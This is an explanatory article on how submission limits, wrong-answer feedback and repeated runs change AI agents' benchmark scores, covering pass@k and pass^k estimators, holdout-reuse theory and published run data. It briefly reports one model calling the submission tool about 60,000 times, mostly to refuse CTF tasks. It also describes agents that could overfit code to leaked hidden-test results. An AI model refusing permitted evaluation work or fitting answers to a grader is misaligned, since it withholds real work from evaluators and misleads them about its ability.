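# How submission limits and feedback on wrong answers change the scores of AI agents on benchmarks

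## What counts as an attempt, a submission and feedback

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how much an AI model can do on its own, over many steps, with tools such as a command line. The usual result is a success rate, the share of tasks the agent solved. Two easily overlooked settings can affect this rate. The submission limit is the number of answers the agent may submit before the evaluator counts the task as failed. Feedback is whatever the benchmark sends back to the agent after a wrong answer. Success rates on identical tasks are hard to compare if one agent could answer only once and the other could answer five times, with a message after each mistake.

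Comparing them is harder still because people who build and run benchmarks use the word "attempt" for several different things.

### The parts of a benchmark

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria.

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the agent works on an isolated computer, the sandbox, and has to find a hidden text string called a flag, often in a fixed format such as a word followed by curly brackets. It may have to search files, decode data or get past a weakness in a program. In a software repair task, the agent gets a body of code and a description of a fault, and its answer is the changed code. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this type, takes its faults from public reports on popular Python projects. According to Anthropic, a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking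 the ones that already worked. Hidden tests are deciding tests that the evaluator keeps out of the agent's reach. The two kinds of task differ in how much an evaluator can usefully tell the agent about a failure, because a flag either matches or doesn't, while a failed repair can still pass nine tests out of ten.

The model produces text and requests for actions. The harness is the software around it that passes messages, carries out the actions and enforces limits. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The submission limit and the wording of the wrong-answer message are part of the harness, so they are part of what a success rate measures.

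*Inspect* is a widely used open-source evaluation harness developed by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. In its introductory CTF example, the agent has a command line and a to-do list as tools, and a scorer checks whether its answer is correct. The scorer is a short function that passes any answer containing the flag. For a code repair, the scorer would be a test suite, and for an essay it might be another model acting as judge.

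Finally, a run can have a budget. Inspect users can cap the tokens a model consumes (the word fragments it reads and writes), the number of messages or the elapsed time, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Agents* explains. The budget is separate from the submission limit, and a run can reach either one first. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made CTF benchmark for Inspect, has one parameter for wrong submissions and another for messages.

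### The submission loop

Inspect's standard agent is a function named react(), after a 2022 paper on interleaving reasoning with action. In the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, the manual page for this function, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives its instructions and the task, and calls a tool.
2. The harness carries out the call and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads it and calls another tool, for as long as it likes within the budget.
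3. When the model considers itself finished, it calls a special tool, submit(), with its answer.
4. The task's scorer grades the answer, with a value of 1.0 counting as correct.
5. If the answer is correct, or no submissions remain, the run ends. Otherwise the harness adds a message that the answer was wrong, and the model goes back to work with the whole conversation so far still available to it, subject to the length the model can handle.

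By default the agent gets one submission, so the last branch never happens. An evaluator can allow more by changing the "attempts" parameter, which the introductory CTF example sets to three. The evaluator can also replace the wrong-answer message with other fixed text, or with a function that writes a new message each time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's reference page, *inspect_ai.agent*, that function receives the conversation and the scores, so the message can depend on how the answer failed.

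A different message can look similar in a run's log. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, perhaps because it announced a tool call but didn't make it, react() sends a message asking it to proceed or submit. This message doesn't indicate whether any answer is right.

The UK AI Security Institute says that allowing several submissions is often a good model of the underlying work, because an engineer can try to fix a bug several times, with tests reporting success or failure. The comparison is fair where a working engineer would have those tests, but weaker for a repair benchmark with hidden tests, because each rejected submission gives the agent a result from tests that the benchmark's designers meant to withhold. Whether this feedback is realistic depends on the job the benchmark is supposed to represent, so no single default suits every benchmark.

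### Three things called "attempts"

An "attempt" can mean a fresh run, which is one execution of a task from a clean start, with a new sandbox and no memory of earlier executions. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and Inspect users repeat tasks over "epochs". The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes giving nine models "10 attempts" at each of 71 CTF tasks, meaning ten runs rather than ten answers. Within each run, the agent could submit any number of flags until it found the right one, overflowed the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

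"Attempt" can also mean a submission, which is one answer handed to the scorer within a run, as in react()'s parameter. The agent remembers its earlier submissions and everything it did to reach them. Submission counts need care because a submission may not be a serious try at the task. One model in the institute's CTF study called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs, about 85 times per run, mostly to refuse the task. A limit of three submissions would have ended such a run at the third refusal.

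The remaining meaning is a technical retry, where the harness repeats something because the machinery failed. Inspect has several of these:

- react() can repeat a model call that ended in a refusal by a content filter. The run carries on from where it was.
- A separate setting reruns a whole task after an error such as a lost connection or a dead sandbox.
- A command for running many evaluations has an option, in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect eval-set*, whose name is "retry-attempts" and whose default is 10. It has nothing to do with the "attempts" in react(), whose default is 1.

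The agent does not learn from any of these that an answer was wrong. Ideally they do not change the success rate either, but they can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* warns that a bug in the agent may appear only on certain inputs. The agent then gets extra tries at those tasks and is more likely to succeed on them, so the institute advises evaluators to check afterwards whether results on retried tasks differ from the rest.

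Scores also depend on which failures count as wrong answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scorer crash and one answer for which the judge gave no readable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two tasks. If the evaluator had treated the other two as wrong answers, the accuracy would have been 0.25.

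These confusions occur in working code. The Inspect version of 3CB, a collection of CTF tasks, had a setting for the number of action cycles an agent could take. According to the changelog in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the code wrongly passed this number to react() as "attempts", which sets how many answers the agent may submit, until a fix in May 2026.

From here on, "run" means an execution from a fresh start, "submission" means an answer within a run, and "technical retry" covers repairs to the evaluation system.

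### How much the agent is told

Feedback on a wrong submission can range from silence to something close to the solution. The examples below are invented.

| Feedback | After a wrong flag | After a failed repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | No sign of whether the flag was right | No sign of whether the repair passed |
| Verdict | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| Numerical score | Seldom available, since a flag matches or doesn't | "7 of 10 tests passed" |
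| Itemised feedback | "The format is right, one name is wrong" | The names of the three failed tests, with their error output |
| Hint written with the answer in view | "Look for traces of a deleted account" | "The fault is in the date parser" |

The order is rough because a vague itemised message may help an agent less than an exact number, and how much either helps depends on what the agent can do with it.

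When the limit is above one, an agent can get feedback even if the message contains none. The react() loop continues only after a wrong answer, so an agent that is still running can infer that its last answer was wrong. To avoid giving this feedback, an evaluator must let the run continue after correct answers too, or collect several answers together. The agent can't use a verdict on its last permitted submission, so with a limit of three it can act on at most two verdicts.

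An agent told only that its submission is "incorrect" can't tell whether the answer was wrong or badly formatted. Some of Inspect's scorers look for an answer in a required format and mark the submission incorrect if that format is missing. The UK AI Security Institute describes a separate field in which the scorer records the reason, so the evaluator can distinguish the two cases.

The software already supports richer feedback. A scorer can attach a written explanation to its score, and the function that writes the wrong-answer message receives both. An evaluator could forward the score as numerical feedback or the explanation as itemised feedback. If the explanation mentions the expected answer, forwarding it would reveal that answer to the agent.

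A model can also get a hint without submitting a wrong answer. In one of Inspect's tutorial examples, the model may ask for help before answering a question, and it then receives a hint that the task's author wrote in advance. This is the same kind of information as in the table's last row, but it doesn't depend on a submission. Similarly, Inspect has a mode in which humans do the tasks for comparison, and an optional setting lets them check their score while they work. That setting gives them information that an agent with a single submission lacks.

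Submissions and feedback from the scorer are separate from the checks an agent runs with its own tools. An agent repairing software can write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and watch the test pass. In a CTF, it can try a recovered password on the program that asks for one. These checks use up budget but no submissions, so the agent can still run them when it is allowed only one submission. But the agent bases its tests on its own reading of the problem. If it has misunderstood the fault report, its tests may pass while the hidden tests fail, and only feedback from the scorer would reveal this before the run ends. The checks are separate only if the agent can't run the scorer's tests itself. If those tests are in the sandbox, the agent can run them as often as it likes, and the submission limit restricts very little.

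### One task under three settings

One 3CB task asks the agent to find three users that someone created on a computer, some of whom may since have been hidden or deleted. The flag is their names in alphabetical order, separated by commas, inside FLAG{...}. Suppose the correct flag is FLAG{dana,eli,mira}, and the agent finds dana and mira in the list of accounts. It then mistakes a leftover folder named "temp" for the third user's and submits FLAG{dana,mira,temp}.

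If an agent is allowed only one submission, a wrong answer ends the run as a failure. The agent never learns that the answer was wrong, so the evaluator can't tell whether it would have found the mistake if it had known there was one.

If the agent gets three submissions and a verdict on each, it learns that its first string is wrong, but not whether the error is in a name, the order or the format. Its notes show that two names came from the account list and one was a guess from a folder. It doubts the guess, searches the system logs, finds that someone deleted an account for eli, and submits FLAG{dana,mira,eli}. This is wrong too. The agent has good evidence for all three names, so it rereads the instructions, notices that the names must be in alphabetical order, and submits the correct flag. The run counts as a success. The first verdict led the agent to investigate further, and the second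 led it to fix the order of the names.

With three fresh runs of one submission each, the first run fails as before. The second starts with a new sandbox and an empty conversation, so the agent has no record that "temp" was wrong and may well make the same mistake again. Suppose it does. In the third run, it happens to read the logs early, finds all three names, puts them in order and submits the correct flag. It started this run knowing no more than it did at the start of the first, but took a different path.

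The score in that last case depends on how the runs are combined. Under the 3CB rule, a task counts as solved if at least one run succeeds, so the agent gets full credit. Inspect averages over runs by default, which gives the same three runs a score of one third.

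## What probability theory predicts

Simple probability formulas predict how much a score should rise when an agent gets more runs or more submissions. The two cases need different formulas because an agent remembers its earlier submissions but not its earlier runs.

### Fresh runs: pass@k and pass^k

If an agent has the same chance p of solving a task in every fresh run, it fails k runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, usually called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is p^k.

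The evaluator doesn't know p, only that c out of n runs succeeded. Using c/n in place of p gives a biased estimate of pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator makes two runs. The true pass@2 is 75%. The evaluator will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time, which give estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%. On average, the estimate is 62.5%, which is too low.

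Chen and colleagues' own estimator counts groups of runs instead. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n recorded runs ("n choose k"), and C(n−c, k) of these groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction of groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Any k of the recorded runs are k independent runs, so each group contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single run succeeds. Averaging over groups doesn't change the expected value. For example, five runs with two successes form ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The evaluator computes this estimate for each task and averages the results.

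Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs such an agent to work every time. The estimator now counts the groups that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the same five runs, only one of the ten pairs consists of two successes, so pass^2 is 10%. Six of the other pairs contain one success and one failure, which is enough for pass@2 but not for pass^2. The shortcut (c/n)^k would give 16%, and on average it overestimates pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs per task, describes both methods, so readers need to know which one produced a given pass^k figure. When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal c/n. At higher k they can differ widely. In *Bank-World* (2026), one model solved 80% of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight runs,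 but only 32% of them all eight times.

Both estimators can mislead in a few ways:

- The runs must not affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the condition that earlier runs leave the external state unchanged for later ones. An agent that edits a shared database breaks it.
- n is a number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who put the number of test cases in a single submission in its place. A repair that passes seven of ten tests is one failure, not seven successes.
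- No successes in n runs gives an estimate of 0% for every k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the true chance may still be above zero. An agent with a 5% chance per run fails ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. The evaluator would then report a pass@10 of 0% when the true value is 40%.

### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

Pass@3 can't be calculated from a published pass@1 of 30% alone, because the same average fits very different agents. If the agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on every run, pass@3 is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@k stays at 30% for any k. Any other spread of difficulty with the same average gives a pass@3 between these two values, because differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower pass@k, and more runs can't lower it below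 pass@1.

Tasks in real benchmarks can differ widely in difficulty. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a software engineering agent with a pass@1 of 33.2%. If all tasks were equally difficult, its pass@5 would be 86.7%, but the reported figure was 49.5%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how the spread of success chances across tasks affects pass@k at large k. For a task with a single-run success chance of p, the chance of failing every run shrinks exponentially, because each run multiplies it by 1 − p. The average over tasks can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough tasks have chances very close to zero. These few tasks make up nearly all of those still unsolved after many runs. To predict pass@k, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to the single-run chances of all tasks and compute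 the average from it. This method requires success counts for each task, which a published average doesn't contain. The prediction also depends on the shape of the fitted distribution near zero, where success is too rare to show up in the available runs.

Variation in difficulty across tasks can also reverse the ranking of two agents when more submissions are allowed. For example, a hypothetical Agent A always solves the same 40% of the tasks and never solves the others, while a hypothetical Agent B has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt.

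| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 30% |
| pass@2 | 40% | 51% |
| pass@3 | 40% | 65.7% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 97.2% |
| pass^3 | 40% | 2.7% |

Agent A scores higher with one run, and Agent B scores higher with two or more. Someone who can check the answers and discard the wrong ones should prefer B, while someone who has to rely on each answer should prefer A. As k grows, pass@k depends more and more on tasks the agent is unlikely to solve in a single run, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that in the limit it becomes the share of tasks the agent has any chance of solving. The ranking of two versions of one model can also change with k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve up to k = 256, because further training can move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions. With few runs per task, random noise also often makes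 pass@k rankings unstable, according to *Don't Pass@k* (2025).

### Several submissions within one run

Within a run, the agent's later submissions depend on its earlier ones, so (1 − p)^k no longer applies. Let r_j be the chance that submission j is right, given that the j − 1 submissions before it were wrong. The chance of failing all k is the product of the separate chances of failing, and

success within k submissions = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_k)

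or 1 − Π(1 − r_j) for short. This needs no assumption of independence, because each r_j already takes the earlier failures into account.

If r_1 = 0.6, r_2 = 0.2 and r_3 = 0.1, then 600 of 1,000 runs succeed at the first submission. Of the remaining 400, 80 succeed at the second, and of the 320 still left, 32 succeed at the third. The total is 712 successes, or 71.2%. An evaluator who assumed a 60% chance at every submission would expect 93.6%. Runs that use up their budget before submitting again count as failures, so a tight budget lowers the later r_j even if the agent would have found the answer eventually.

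This quantity is easy to confuse with pass@k, and an evaluator can use both at once. The agent above has a pass@1 of 71.2% with a limit of three submissions. With a limit of one, its pass@1 would probably be about 60%, but it could be higher, because an agent that knows it has three submissions may check its first answer less carefully, which would lower r_1.

Usually r_j, the success rate of the jth submission among runs that reach it, falls as j rises. One reason is that the runs still going after a failure are mostly on harder tasks. Suppose each submission has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, and the agent learns nothing from its failures. The first submission succeeds 60% of the time. Seven-eighths of the failures are on the hard tasks, so the second submission succeeds 37.5% of the time and the third about 31%.

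A common way to describe a spread of difficulty is the beta distribution, which *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses for repeated runs. It has two parameters, α and β, and an average chance of α/(α + β). If submissions are independent draws on tasks of this kind, then

r_j = α / (α + β + j − 1)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, this gives 60%, 20% and 12%. These are close to the figures in the example above, and they come only from differences between tasks.

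The other reason is that errors repeat. The agent's wrong reasoning is still in the conversation, and the agent may build on it or submit a variant of the same answer. Yang models this by giving the first submission a success chance of p0 and every later one a lower chance of p1. Success within k is then p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(k−1)], which is the general formula with r_1 = p0 and all the other r_j equal to p1. The model treats all tasks as equally hard, so when it is fitted to data, any drop that comes from harder tasks will look like harm from the old conversation. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can give the agent fresh runs on the tasks it failed. If these succeed more often than second submissions do, the old conversation is probably lowering the agent's chance of success.

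Feedback can have the opposite effect on r_j. An agent that submitted the right flag in the wrong format may be almost certain to succeed once it knows about the format. An agent choosing from a short list of candidates also becomes more likely to succeed each time it can rule one out.

### Five sources of gain

A score can rise with more tries for at least five reasons, and they don't all support the same conclusion about the agent.

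The simplest is another draw, which can help without any feedback. Models choose their words partly at random, so a new run may take a better path than earlier ones, as the third fresh run did in the 3CB example above.

Another attempt helps little, however, if the agent has no signal of when to stop. If an agent produces three independent answers, each with a 30% chance of being right, at least one is right 65.7% of the time. But if it must submit one of the three and picks at random, its chance is still 30%. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of k answers. One version of their code-writing model, Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer. With 100 answers per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best answer, but only 44.5% when they picked the answer with the highest average word probability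 under the model.

Feedback can be wrong if the scorer makes mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) finds that when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more retries raise the chance that it accepts an answer but don't make the accepted answers more accurate. Suppose each submission has a 30% chance of being right and accepted, and a 10% chance of being wrong and accepted. With one submission, the score is 40%, of which 10 points come from wrong answers. With three submissions, the score is 78.4%, of which 19.6 points come from wrong answers. Wrong answers still make up a quarter of the successes, but their number has nearly doubled.

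A rejection also eliminates a wrong answer, which matters when there are few candidates. Diagnostic information also changes how likely the remaining answers are. "Incorrect" removes one string from the list of possible flags, while "one name is wrong" also removes every other ordering of the same three names. A capable agent can infer some of what went wrong from a bare verdict, as in the 3CB example. How much it infers depends on its notes and judgement, so the resulting gain reflects ability, unlike a gain from crossing off options.

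The last source is extra computation. Three fresh runs may use three full budgets. Three submissions in one run share a single budget, but the agent tends to use more of it than it would with one submission, which would end the run. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) treats repeated tries as a way of using a fixed budget, and converts pass@k into the share of tasks solved for a given cost. This makes comparisons between protocols fairer, because an agent with one submission and three times the budget might have done just as well.

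| Protocol | Another draw | Signal to stop | Elimination | Diagnosis | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh runs, any success counts | Yes | Yes, from the evaluator afterwards | No | No | Up to three budgets |
| Three submissions with verdicts | Partly, with the old conversation in view | Yes | Yes | Only what the agent infers | Up to one budget |
| Three submissions with itemised feedback | Partly, with the old conversation in view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to one budget |
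| One submission, triple budget | Only if the agent starts over by itself | No | No | Only from its own checks | Up to three budgets |

### The arithmetic of guessing

An agent that knows nothing still gains from more tries. On a question with four options, it has a 25% chance of success with one submission. In three separate runs with one guess each, it may repeat a wrong guess, so its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%. With three submissions in one run, it can avoid the options it has already tried. The chance that its next guess is right, r_j, then rises from 1/4 to 1/3 to 1/2, and its overall chance of success is 75%. In general, k guesses among m options succeed with probability k/m if the agent eliminates wrong ones, and 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k if it doesn't.

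Guessing also narrows the gap between agents' scores. Suppose each question has four options, one agent knows 40% of the answers, another knows 60%, and both guess when they don't know. With one submission per question, they score 55% and 70% on average. With three submissions and feedback that lets them rule out wrong answers, they score 85% and 90%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, although neither agent's knowledge has changed.

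A flag is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer because there are vastly more possible strings. But an agent may have narrowed down the possibilities before guessing. In the 3CB task with three user names, an agent that has all three names but overlooks the instruction about alphabetical order has six possible orderings to choose from. It has a one in six chance of being right with one submission, and a one in two chance with three different submissions. Measuring how often agents guess like this requires checking the run records.

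### How much information feedback can carry

The number of possible verdict sequences limits how much an agent can learn from the scorer. If a run stops at the first success, k submissions can turn out in only k + 1 ways: success at one of the k submissions, or no success. Recording which of these happened takes at most log2(k + 1) bits, which is 2 bits for three submissions and about 3.5 bits for ten. The average information is lower when some outcomes are rarer than others. For the agent with chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 1.4 bits.

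Itemised feedback can carry much more information. The results of t tests can form 2^t patterns, so each message carries up to t bits. Three submissions against ten tests could yield up to 30 bits, though the agent can't act on the 10 from its final submission. A score such as "7 of 10 tests passed" falls in between, with 11 possible values and up to about 3.5 bits.

An invented task shows how much the difference matters. The agent has two submissions to guess a hidden list of ten yes-or-no answers, and it starts with no information about any of them. There are 1,024 possible lists.

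- After a bare verdict, it can only try another list. Its chance of success within two submissions is 2 in 1,024, or 0.2%.
- If the scorer also gives the number of correct items, the agent can choose a different second list for each possible score. Its chance rises to 11 in 1,024, or 1.1%.
- If the scorer names the wrong items, the agent reverses them and is certain to be right on its second submission.

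*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this point. It describes cases in which learning from rich feedback in words is exponentially faster than learning from a reward alone.

In the first case in the list, an agent that is still running has received the same message, "incorrect", after every submission. Its second and third submissions are therefore the same whatever the hidden answer is, apart from differences due to its own random choices or what it finds with its tools. With k submissions, it can test a list of k candidates, and its chance of success is at most k times the chance of its best candidate. This is still close to zero if the answer could be any string, and it is the 75% worked out above if there are four options.

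A few bits of feedback can still have a large effect on the score. If there are only four options, two bits are enough to triple a guesser's success rate. Bits also measure only how many different messages are possible, not how useful a message is to a particular agent. One agent may be unable to use a long error report that would let another solve the task.

### What the theory of reused test sets adds

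A similar problem arose in machine learning before there were AI agents. Developers train a model on one set of data and measure it on a separate set, the holdout. The score is trustworthy if they use the holdout only once. If they change the model in response to the score and measure again, later models may fit peculiarities of the holdout and score higher on it than they would on new data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboard of a prediction competition, in which competitors submit lists of predicted labels and the organiser returns a score. The attacker submits k lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than 50% by luck, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. This combines their small lucky advantages. With n labels behind the leaderboard, the apparent advantage over chance grows in proportion to √(k/n), although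 the attacker knows nothing about the subject. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used for the leaderboard, the attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, but the final list was still no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that restricting the feedback can prevent this. In one of their arguments, they count the possible messages, as above. Suppose any analysis chosen in advance would mislead with probability at most β. If the analyst chooses the analysis after receiving feedback that can take N different values, that probability is at most N × β. With k bits of feedback, N is at most 2^k.

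Their best-known method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets the holdout result with added noise, and the method deducts one unit from a fixed allowance. The holdout can then support very many checks, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

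Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.05 a competitor's published score can improve only about 20 times, however often they submit, which limits the number of possible score histories. Blum and Hardt prove that the error is then at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so the bound grows very slowly with more submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, a hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large. The Ladder's guarantee applies to each competitor separately, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant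 holds.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies a stricter Ladder to AI agents that develop machine learning models. After each submission, the agent learns only whether it has beaten its previous best. With 5,000 data points, up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the paper's guarantee is that the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh.

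These results apply directly when the agent's task is to build a model that the scorer measures on sampled data. They also apply, roughly, when a developer keeps adjusting an agent and rerunning the same benchmark. In that case the tasks correspond to the data points, and the risk is that the agent will do worse on new tasks of the same kind.

The theorems are much less informative about a single flag, because they limit the gap between a measured score and a true score over a whole population, and a single flag has no such population. If the agent submits the right string, the answer is correct even if the agent guessed it. Whether a lucky third guess should count as a success depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, so a bound on overfitting cannot settle it.

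Hidden tests for a code repair are an intermediate case. They sample what the repaired program should do, so an agent that learns which tests failed could overfit by writing code that satisfies those tests and little else. But nobody draws such tests at random from a population, and there are often too few for the theorems to give a useful bound. Even with ten randomly drawn tests and a single submission, the standard bound behind these proofs allows a gap of 43 percentage points, at 95% confidence, between the pass rate on those tests and the pass rate in the population. The argument still holds qualitatively, because a bare verdict gives the agent less to fit its code to than a list of failed tests does.

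## Experiments and repeated runs that vary the number of tries

Researchers can test these formulas by running one agent on the same tasks many times, or by changing how many answers it may submit, while keeping other settings the same. But extra tries usually use more computation, which alone could explain a higher score.

### Eight runs of each banking task

*Bank-World* tests agents on office work at two simulated banks, such as reconciling records, asking for approval and posting payments. It has 25 single-turn tasks, in which the agent gets one assignment, and 25 multi-turn tasks, in which a simulated manager answers the agent's questions and can change the instructions. Four models did every task eight times, starting fresh from the same state each time. A run counted as a success only if it met every scored requirement.

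The published results include pass^8 and the number of tasks each model never solved, and pass@8 can be calculated from the second figure. For example, Gemini 4 Argon never solved 6 of the 25 single-turn tasks, so its pass@8 is 19/25, or 76%. Pass@2 equals (2 × pass@1) − pass^2, because doubling pass@1 double-counts pairs of runs in which both succeeded.

| Setting | Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
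|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 52.6% | 76% | 0% |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 51.3% | 68% | 24% |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 51.6% | 80% | 4% |
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 65.9% | 80% | 32% |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 52.7% | 76% | 4% |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 58.4% | 72% | 8% |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 57.0% | 88% | 0% |
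| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 48.7% | 56% | 20% |

On single-turn tasks, Gemini beats Opus if one success in eight runs is enough, but loses if all eight must succeed. The contrast is wider between Grok and Sol on multi-turn tasks, where Grok solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, while Sol solved only 14 at least once but five every time. Sol ranks second of the four on pass@1 but last on pass@2.

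Some of these differences may be due to luck. *Bank-World* gives 95% intervals for pass@1 but not for pass@8 or pass^8. The intervals are wide, with Sol's multi-turn rate of 42.5% having one from 25.5% to 59.5%. The results for individual tasks allow a rough check on the other two measures. Gemini solved six single-turn tasks that Opus never solved, and Opus solved four that Gemini never solved, which is about the split that tossing a coin would produce. Gemini's pass^8 of 0% also depends on a few runs. It succeeded in seven of eight runs on each of six tasks, so one more success on each would have raised its score to 24%, level with Opus.

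The evidence for a difference between Grok and Sol is stronger. Grok solved nine multi-turn tasks that Sol never solved, and Sol solved one that Grok never did. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these ten tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The 2% figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because this comparison has the widest gap in the table and was not chosen in advance.

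Grading errors also affect pass^8 more than pass@1, because one run wrongly marked as failed makes the whole task count as failed. Such errors are a real possibility here, since a model did part of the grading. When Opus judged 64 of the runs twice from identical records, its decision on full success changed for two of them.

The runs also show that repetition doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. Gemini made the same wrong payments in all eight runs, apparently because it left a $275 unpaid debt out of the calculation. Opus and Sol got the division right in every run.

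Computation can't explain why the models' order changes between pass@8 and pass^8, because both come from the same eight runs. It may explain part of the rise from pass@1 to pass@8, since eight runs take eight times as much computation as one. No model had a single run with eight times the budget for comparison. The models also did different amounts of work per run. In the median single-turn run, Gemini made almost 150 tool calls and Sol made 27.

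### Ten runs in the joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, the UK, Japan and six other members of an international network. In the cybersecurity part, the institutes tested two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 professional-level CTF tasks of Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. Each model had ten runs per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per run.

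On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some but not all of its ten runs, and Model E did so for 39. Pass@10 counts these tasks as solved but pass^10 does not, so pass@10 is 57 percentage points higher than pass^10 for Model F and 49 points higher for Model E.

Some of that variation comes from faults in the tasks. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten runs. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. The search can't show that these problems caused the failures, but an agent that fails because of a timeout and succeeds the next time looks unreliable even though the test environment was at fault.

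The exercise uses the word "attempts" for fresh runs. Its closing advice says that the models responded differently to temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, and to the "maximum number of attempts", and recommends tuning such settings for each model before a full evaluation. The temperature half of this rests on an experiment with several values. The other half doesn't. The list of settings gives only one number of attempts, ten, with other values "extrapolated", and the analysis looks at how the average success rate settles down as more of the ten runs are included. Nobody gave one group of agents a maximum of three tries and another group a maximum of ten. (The explanation that follows the advice is about temperature alone, and it swaps the two models: in the results, Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F hardly changed.)

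The analysis does show that the uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, so extending to ten runs added little precision. An evaluator who wants pass@10 still needs at least ten runs.

Seah and colleagues don't state a submission limit, but their transcripts show that agents could submit again after a rejection. In one run, Model F gave up after the scorer rejected the same answer several times. Even the success rate for a single run therefore includes some benefit from repeated submissions.

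The exercise also has evidence on computation, because the institutes doubled the token limit to five million. This produced almost no additional successes, even though Model E had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Repetition may explain the result, since the analysts found nearly identical consecutive reasoning steps in 55% of Model E's runs. A model stuck in such a loop can use up extra tokens without making progress, while a fresh run gives it a chance of taking a different path. The result is some evidence against treating tries and tokens as interchangeable, but it is not a full test of the computation objection, because ten runs can use ten times the tokens and the institutes only doubled them.

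### More runs or longer runs

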